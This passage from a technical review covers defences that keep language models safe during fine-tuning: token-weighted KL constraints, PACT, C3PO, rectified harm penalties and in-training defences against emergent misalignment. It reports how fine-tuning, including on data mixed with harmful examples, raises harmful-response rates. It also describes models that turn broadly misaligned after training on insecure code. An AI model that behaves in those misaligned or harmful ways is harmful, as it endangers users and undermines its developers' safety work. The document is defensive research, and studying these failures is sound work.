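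They also designed a constraint to protect the opening tokens during later fine-tuning, with the safety-trained model as reference. The loss is

`−Σ_t (2/beta_t) · ln σ( beta_t · ln[ π(y_t|x,y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x,y_<t) ] )`

with beta_t = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Each token starts with the same gradient as in ordinary fine-tuning, and the gradient weakens as the token becomes more likely than under the reference. After an increase of 2 nats in log probability, it is at 4 percent of its normal strength where beta_t is 2, but still at 90 percent where beta_t is 0.1.

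The table shows results for the safety-trained Llama model, which gave harmful responses to 1.5 percent of requests before fine-tuning. None of the three datasets was harmful.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful responses, ordinary | Harmful responses, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
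| Grade-school mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint preserved most of the safety behavior but somewhat reduced mathematics performance. On Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning on these datasets had barely reduced safety, so the constraint had little loss to prevent. Not all safety training is this shallow, since Sun and colleagues found high KL throughout responses to safety prompts.

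### Protecting particular tokens

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) choose which tokens to protect by their identity. They look for the tokens, such as "I", "cannot" and "but", whose probability safety training raises most on harmful requests. Their method, PACT, applies a KL penalty to the top 50, with more weight on those whose probability rose most.

Each part was tested by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify news articles, with 10 percent harmful examples mixed into the data. Each row of the table adds one change to the setup in the row above.

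| Penalty | Task accuracy | Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | Harmful responses, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL on the full vocabulary | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| Only the 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| Weights for importance | 89.2% | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| Reference corrected for harmful context | 88.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| Correction fades at later tokens | 89.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |

On HarmBench, most of the improvement came from correcting the reference. When a training example is harmful, the reference model is also conditioned on the harmful text, which can lower its probability of refusing. A penalty that keeps the policy close to this weakened reference gives little protection. PACT therefore mixes in the reference model's predictions based on the response alone.

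When the data contained no harmful examples, PACT had only a small benefit. The rate of harmful responses on HarmBench was 6 percent with PACT and 8 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, and task accuracy was 2.3 points lower with PACT. The ten highest-ranked tokens include no non-English words, so PACT may be less protective on prompts in other languages, which are often rare.

### Penalties on prompts outside the task

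A trainer can also add prompts on which the policy should stay the same. If these prompts have a KL penalty but no reward, the optimal policy on them is the reference model. Raising a kind of prompt's share of the data from 0.01 to 5 percent gives its penalty 500 times as much influence on the shared parameters.

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky et al., 2024) uses this idea to teach a model instructions that apply only in some contexts, such as leaving emojis out of emails to one's boss. Its method, C3PO, applies DPO to prompts where the instruction is relevant. It adds two losses that preserve the original model's responses, one on unrelated prompts and one on prompts that look relevant but aren't. For each instruction, the researchers generated 960 prompts that only looked relevant and sampled 960 unrelated ones.

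Across 100 instructions, C3PO scored 0.56 (on a scale from −1 to 1) for following the instruction where it applied and 0.15 for changing behavior where it didn't. DPO on the relevant prompts alone scored 0.33 and 0.52, respectively, so it changed behavior more where the instruction didn't apply.

The two added losses raise the likelihood of responses sampled from the original model. When Stephan and colleagues replaced them with a KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token, the model followed instructions much less well. Averaged over all the original model's responses, the two kinds of loss differ only by a constant, so the difference in results probably comes from using few samples or from how strongly each loss was weighted. The instructions mostly concerned style, not safety. The method also protects only the kinds of prompt that someone thinks to include.

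A KL penalty on the training prompts can also protect behavior on other prompts. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) studies a failure in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Adding a KL penalty toward the original model suppressed this broad misalignment. The penalty was computed only on the fine-tuning data, so its effect on unrelated questions must have come through shared parameters.

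The same penalty made it harder to learn a harmless arithmetic task that required behavior unlike the original model's. A KL penalty discourages a change whether or not the trainer wants it. Kaczér and colleagues also cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found the protection fragile, because a little further training without the penalty brought the misalignment back.

Mixing in ordinary examples of good behavior worked best overall when the trainer chose them well. Kaczér and colleagues selected examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. They also removed refusals, because including them had made answers to general questions less coherent. Randomly chosen examples still let the model learn its task but were less effective at preventing misalignment.

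### Stopping safe prompts from offsetting unsafe ones

The rectified constraint of Peng and colleagues, which sets every safe response's harm score to zero, deals with averaging directly. With C(x,y) as the harm score, their objective for a given multiplier λ is

`maximize  E[ r(x,y) ] − beta · KL − λ · E[ max( 0, C(x,y) ) ]`

Suppose a prompt with a frequency of 0.0001 gets responses with a harm score of 5, and all other responses score −10. The ordinary average is about −10, which looks safe. The rectified average, which counts negative scores as zero, is 0.0005, which violates the constraint because it is above zero. Peng and colleagues prove that the rectified problem, with λ chosen to enforce the constraint, is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe. In training, they optimize safe rollouts for reward alone and unsafe rollouts for reward minus λ times harm.

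Rectification prevents offsetting, but training still rarely samples rare prompts, and the penalty acts only when it does. A violation of 0.0005 is also hard to distinguish from noise. The penalty relies on a learned harm score, which may be wrong on unfamiliar prompts.

A trainer could rectify KL in the same way, by penalizing only the amount above a limit on each prompt. In the earlier example of nine prompts at 1 nat and a tenth at 51, the average KL of 6 nats is within a limit of 10, but the tenth prompt exceeds that limit by 41 nats, so the average excess is 4.1. The trainer would need many rollouts per prompt, because with few, noise would put some prompts over the limit when their true KL is below it.

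### When the reference model is unsafe

Staying close to the reference model is undesirable on some prompts because the reference itself responds harmfully. Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6 percent of the requests that Qi and colleagues used, and Gemma-7B to 85.4 percent.

A strong KL penalty can preserve much of the reference model's harmful behavior that a weaker penalty would let training correct. If the reference model responds harmfully to a prompt 68.6 percent of the time, and safe responses receive a reward 1 higher than harmful ones, the optimal policy is still harmful 45 percent of the time at beta = 1 and 23 percent at beta = 0.5. At beta = 0.1, the rate falls to 0.01 percent.

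How much this matters depends on how often the reference fails. Removing a harmful response that has probability p under the reference requires a KL of only `−ln(1 − p)`, which is 1.16 nats for a failure rate of 68.6 percent but about a millionth of a nat for a one-in-a-million failure. Training can therefore remove rare faults with very little KL, provided that it samples them or generalizes to them from other examples.

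The same KL limit can be too strict on one prompt and too loose on another. On a prompt where 68.6 percent of the reference model's responses are harmful, a limit of 0.5 nats would leave at least 20 percent of the trained model's responses harmful. On a prompt where only one in a million of the reference model's responses is harmful, the same limit would allow 5 percent of the trained model's responses to be harmful.

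Kaczér and colleagues assume that the original model is aligned, and PACT likewise uses a safety-trained model as its reference. This assumption is reasonable for familiar requests, on which developers have tested the reference. A trainer who knows that the reference has a fault on certain prompts can lower beta on them or choose a safer reference, but nobody has necessarily looked for faults on rare prompts.
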